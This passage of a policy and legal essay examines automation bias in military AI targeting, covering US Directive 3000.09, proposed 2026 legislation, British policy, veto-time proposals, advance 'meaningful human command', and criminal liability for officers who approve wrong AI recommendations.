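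Aversion can also lead to civilian deaths when the machine correctly identifies someone as harmless. An accurate label identifying the object in a stranger's hands as a camera does not help if the soldier ignores it. The Australian trainees seem to have made little use of such labels, though they had good reason to be wary of them.

Both sides in the talks could use the evidence of aversion, but only with care. Opponents of new rules could argue that people in control reject good advice from AI. Supporters of human approval could point to the Israeli personnel who were more reluctant to approve strikes based on information from an AI, and argue that soldiers do not approve strikes automatically, as people fear they will. But that study cannot show whether the personnel's reluctance was good judgement.

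If armies take the clause on automation bias literally, they may just tell crews to be suspicious. Crews who reject more classifications, whether correct or wrong, would look less biased but would be no better at telling a tank from a bus. It would be more useful to ask states to measure how often their crews accept wrong classifications and how often they reject correct ones, and to train and equip them to reduce both.

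## How the findings bear on national rules, training and criminal liability

The United States has had its own rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, separate from the talks in Geneva. The rules include much of what researchers recommend, such as training, clear displays and realistic tests, but they set no standard for how many of a weapon's mistakes a crew has to catch.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

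The latest public version of the American rules is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Besides its general standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, it sets more specific duties:

- The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise that judgement and to use the weapon with appropriate care.
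- The interface must be easy for a trained operator to understand. It must show the system's status, make clear which actions are left to the operator, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it, and test it again after changes.
- The services must periodically review their training, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon cannot do as well as what it can.

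Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces use them. At the second review, they must verify that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow human judgement. Behavioural evidence could be most useful here, because a service would probably have to test crews to demonstrate this. But the directive sets no pass mark. One service might include 100 wrong targets in a test and count how many of the attacks on them its crews stop, while another might only check that crews can find the off switch.

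Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The exemption is practical, and these weapons still go through ordinary testing, but it covers the weapons that give a supervisor the least time to intervene. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that a person can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but does not explain how designers should show that a person would manage this in time.

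The directive never mentions automation bias, and it may not cover much of the software that people worry about most. It applies to weapons that use software to find and rank targets for an operator, but excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". A program like Maven, which proposes targets for many different weapons, could therefore fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating such a chain of software as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

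### Whether the directive changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new version seems to have become public, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use.

A week after the order, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if its revision sped up the introduction of weapons, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. He had some reason for concern, because a January memo from Hegseth had declared that "speed wins". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July for a more modest revision with tighter definitions.

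Congress has mostly asked for information, through a series of requirements in the annual defence bill that Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe in *The NDAA*. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Since the 2026 bill, the Pentagon has had to tell congressional committees about each waiver within 30 days, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that this requirement does not cover later extensions of a waiver beyond the expected period.

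A Senate committee went further in June. Its draft of the 2027 bill would write the human-judgement standard and the review process into law, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets and let people supervise and stop them. The House version would mainly require the Pentagon to update its own policy. Congress had not yet reconciled the two drafts that summer.

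The Senate draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful part for researchers, since accident reports leave out the mistakes that crews caught. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

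### The Political Declaration and the British rules

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, does mention automation bias. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This commitment is broader than the directive because it covers decision-support software and the officers who approve its use.

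Fifty-eight states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024. It is not legally binding, and nobody inspects the training. It is unclear how much the declaration still matters to its main sponsor, now that the Pentagon has made rapid adoption of AI a priority. A state could formally meet the clause with a one-hour slide presentation, although the experiments suggest that practice with deliberate failures is more effective than a warning.

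A British military publication of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. An earlier British policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), promised "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The general standard in the American directive uses "judgment" instead of "control", so Britain seems to demand more.

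The two countries' policies may differ little in practice. The British policy paper also says that supervising a weapon in real time could be an unnecessary constraint, such as when a ship must shoot down very fast missiles. It allows people to exercise control by setting the weapon's limits beforehand. The American standard is similar in this respect. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that a person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Neither country's wording specifies how well a crew has to perform.

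### Better crews or more time

In their study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues call automation bias a "tractable issue". They want qualification standards for users, consistent design, and organisations that regularly review their policies as the technology changes. Their main military evidence that organisations can reduce or worsen the bias is the comparison of Patriot and Aegis crews. The West Point researchers also see promise in training and testing, because cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. Lauren Kahn is an author of both studies, so their conclusions are not independent.

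Their car example shows how little a technical fix can achieve by itself. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles because their controls might not stop drivers from misusing the self-steering feature. Tesla updated the software with more prominent warnings but provided no training, and drivers could ignore parts of the update. American regulators opened a new investigation the following April.

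Knowing a system well may not stop people from trusting it too much either. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Tesla's president at the time, who had tested the feature and became so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. They also cite a study in which drivers who started with a more capable system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. A soldier who moves from a reliable missile defence system to a newer drone could make the same mistake.

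Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that supervision by a person on the loop turns into rubber-stamping under operational pressure. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group also wants suppliers to document a system's training data and known failures before they win a contract.

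The five-second figure rests partly on a laboratory study of drivers taking over from automated cars. According to the group, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and extra time helps little after about seven. But a driver only has to work out where the other cars are, while a supervisor may have to work out whether the men in a lorry are soldiers, and the screen may not show the information needed to tell.

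The group's use of the Patriot accidents is also shaky. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute before the Tornado was shot down, but the group writes that the operator had less than ten seconds. It adds that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less. If that were right, a five-second minimum would be too short to make the difference meaningful.

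Even with a longer delay, the weapon would attack unless someone stopped it. In the drone simulator, operators with a veto had up to 30 seconds but still destroyed some targets that a message had told them to spare. The proposal also exempts urgent defensive systems, so it would not help the crews who have the least time.

The proposal on suppliers is easier to defend. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Maven's image recognition was first trained on images from the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until developers added images from there. An operator could not have discovered this by paying closer attention. Telling crews where a system has been tested would also support the training that Kahn and colleagues recommend.

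Both sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that time is not enough without training, good interfaces and a culture in which operators question the machine. Kahn and colleagues accept that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. The two sides disagree about whether good training can make supervision effective when time is short.

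An experiment could test this by varying both training and the time allowed for a veto. Suppose serving crews supervise a simulated weapon that picks a wrong target once in every 50 attacks. Half of the crews have practised with deliberate failures and half have had standard training. Within each half, some crews have 5 seconds to veto an attack, some 15 and some 60.

If the specially trained crews stopped 60% of mistaken attacks when given five seconds and the others stopped 20%, the case for training would be strong. If both groups stopped about 20% in five seconds and 60% in a minute, crews would mainly need much more time than five seconds. If neither group stopped more than 20% even with a minute, armies would have to rely on limits set before the attack. The researchers would also need to count how many correct attacks the crews stopped, because a crew that stopped every attack would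 also stop all the mistaken ones.

Such a study is feasible. To see 100 mistaken attacks in each of the six groups, researchers would need 5,000 simulated attacks per group, or about 500 hours in all at one attack a minute. They should repeat the test some months later, because a crew may be alert just after training but much less so once the weapon has worked well for a long time.

### Meaningful human command

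If live supervision fails however well operators are trained, a commander could make the important decisions in advance. The Australian researcher Kate Devitt developed this idea in 2023 under the name "meaningful human command". She compared it to an advance care directive, in which patients set out which treatments doctors may give them if they can no longer decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would authorise in detail what a weapon may do later, when events may move too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for a person to stay alert.

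For example, a commander might authorise a weapon to attack armoured vehicles in one valley between midnight and four in the morning, unless it detects people on foot within 200 metres. The commander could spend hours preparing this order, consulting lawyers and running simulations. Nobody would then have to monitor an uneventful screen all night. An inquiry would also have a written record of what the commander intended, which is usually missing after a hurried decision at a console.

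The main objection is that nobody exercises judgement at the moment of attack. An order that was sensible at midnight may be wrong by three if the crew of a broken-down vehicle climbs out to surrender or a family takes shelter behind it. The commander can write exceptions only for foreseen situations that the weapon can recognise.

The medical comparison fails here for two reasons. Doctors and relatives at the bedside can judge whether a patient's directive fits what has happened, but a weapon out of contact can only apply its instructions. The patient also accepts the risk of a badly worded directive for themselves, while a commander imposes that risk on other people.

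How much this objection matters depends on what the advance order replaces. A supervisor with three seconds to stop a ship's gun probably exercises little judgement, so relying on advance orders instead loses little. But when a drone circles a town for two hours, someone could look at each target before the attack. Using advance orders there would give up a real chance to prevent a mistake, perhaps to save on staff or radio links.

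Armies could test whether a commander's written orders control a weapon. The commander would write an order, and the weapon would follow it in 100 simulated missions with unexpected events. The commander would then review every attack without knowing which were the weapon's and which the testers had made up. If the commander would have refused 15 of the weapon's 60 attacks, the order did not express what the commander wanted.

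### Automation bias and criminal intent

When a person approves a wrong recommendation and civilians die, a court has to ask what that person knew and intended. Suppose an officer has two minutes to review a target, a farm building that software has wrongly labelled as a drone workshop. The file also contains a report from that morning saying that displaced families have moved in. The officer approves the strike, and nine people die.

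How the officer handled the report makes a large difference to criminal liability. Kahn and colleagues describe automation bias as reduced vigilance, but add that in severe cases people favour a machine's output even after seeing evidence against it. In criminal law, these two forms of bias are very different states of mind.

Suppose the officer never opened the report because the software had been right for weeks. The most obvious war crime to consider is intentionally attacking civilians, but this officer meant to attack a workshop. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it means that the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. The statute does not say that the mistake must be reasonable. Automation bias therefore helps to explain why the officer lacked intent, rather than serving as an excuse.

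The officer might still have been reckless, which broadly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. If the officer did not know that the software made mistakes, recklessness would be hard to prove. But if the officer had been told in a briefing that one recommendation in ten was wrong, a prosecutor could argue that the officer knowingly gambled with other people's lives by skipping a report that took 30 seconds to read. The defence would reply that the officer's superiors knew the error rate and had approved the software anyway.

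Courts also differ on whether recklessness is enough. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, and held that a "wilful" attack on civilians could include a reckless one. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read their own statute more narrowly. In the Bemba case in 2009, they required the accused to be at least aware that the result would follow in the ordinary course of events, so accepting a risk of it was not enough. An officer who knew the software might attack civilians and used it anyway might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the International Criminal Court's.

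Carelessness without any awareness of the risk would usually meet neither standard. National law may fill part of the gap through offences such as dereliction of duty in military law or gross negligence manslaughter in England. These charges fit much better than a charge of attacking civilians when an officer simply failed to look.

Now suppose the officer read the report and approved the strike anyway. If the officer thought, "There are probably families in there, but the computer has cleared it", the bias offers little protection, because the officer still knew of a serious risk and took it. If the officer was practically certain that only civilians were inside, that would count as knowledge, and even the stricter court could convict.

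In a harder, intermediate case, the officer reads the report but sincerely concludes that it must be out of date, because the software would surely have taken it into account. This is perhaps the purest form of automation bias, because the officer has the contrary evidence but does not believe it. The officer lacks intent, and whether they were reckless depends on whether they still had some doubt.

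The experiments offer indirect evidence on this question. In the first study with the guessing robot, participants who gave way to it were, on average, still unsure of their answers afterwards. If officers are like them, many who follow a machine against the evidence know that they may be killing the wrong people, and recklessness requires that awareness. But an average from a memory game cannot prove what an individual officer thought. Deference can also occur without doubt, since some programmers who missed an AI agent's hidden defects were highly confident.

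A log would record whether the officer opened the report and for how long, which would distinguish failing to look from deferring after looking. It would not establish whether the officer believed the report. An officer might also leave the report closed because they suspected what was in it, and some legal systems treat such wilful blindness much like knowledge.

The Political Declaration's clause on training against automation bias could make convictions for recklessness easier, as well as making mistakes rarer. An officer who has practised catching the software's errors knows that it makes them, and will find it harder to claim complete trust in it. That seems fair if the army also gives the officer time to use the training. If the army demands an approval every 20 seconds, the officer has learned about a risk but has no means to reduce it.

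The commander who made that demand may know more than the officer in the sense that matters for criminal liability. Suppose the commander authorises 1,000 strikes from a list with a 10% error rate and no effective review. The officer knows that any single strike has a one-in-ten chance of being a mistake, while the commander can be practically certain that many strikes will hit the wrong people, without knowing which.

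It is doubtful that such statistical knowledge amounts to criminal intent. Every commander in a long war can foresee that some attacks will go wrong, even when people pick the targets, and the law does not treat all commanders as criminals. A prosecutor would need to show more, such as that the commander ignored a warning or abolished an easy check.

The doctrine of command responsibility may not help. It holds commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that the commanders knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. If the officer who trusted the software committed no crime, the commander is not liable under this doctrine, even if the commander's orders caused the mistake.

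The analysis changes if the weapon attacks unless someone stops it. Suppose the same building appears on a supervisor's screen, and the supervisor has eight seconds to veto the attack but does nothing. Criminal law generally punishes a failure to act only if the person had a duty to act and was able to. Eight seconds may not be enough to open the morning's report, let alone weigh it, so the supervisor may be neither reckless nor negligent. The question is then whether whoever set the eight-second limit and sent the weapon there without reading the report was reckless or negligent.

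Basumallik and colleagues report that the House draft of the American defence bill would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. These procedures would help investigators find the right commander, but a supervisor could also be named as responsible for a decision that nobody could have made in the time available.
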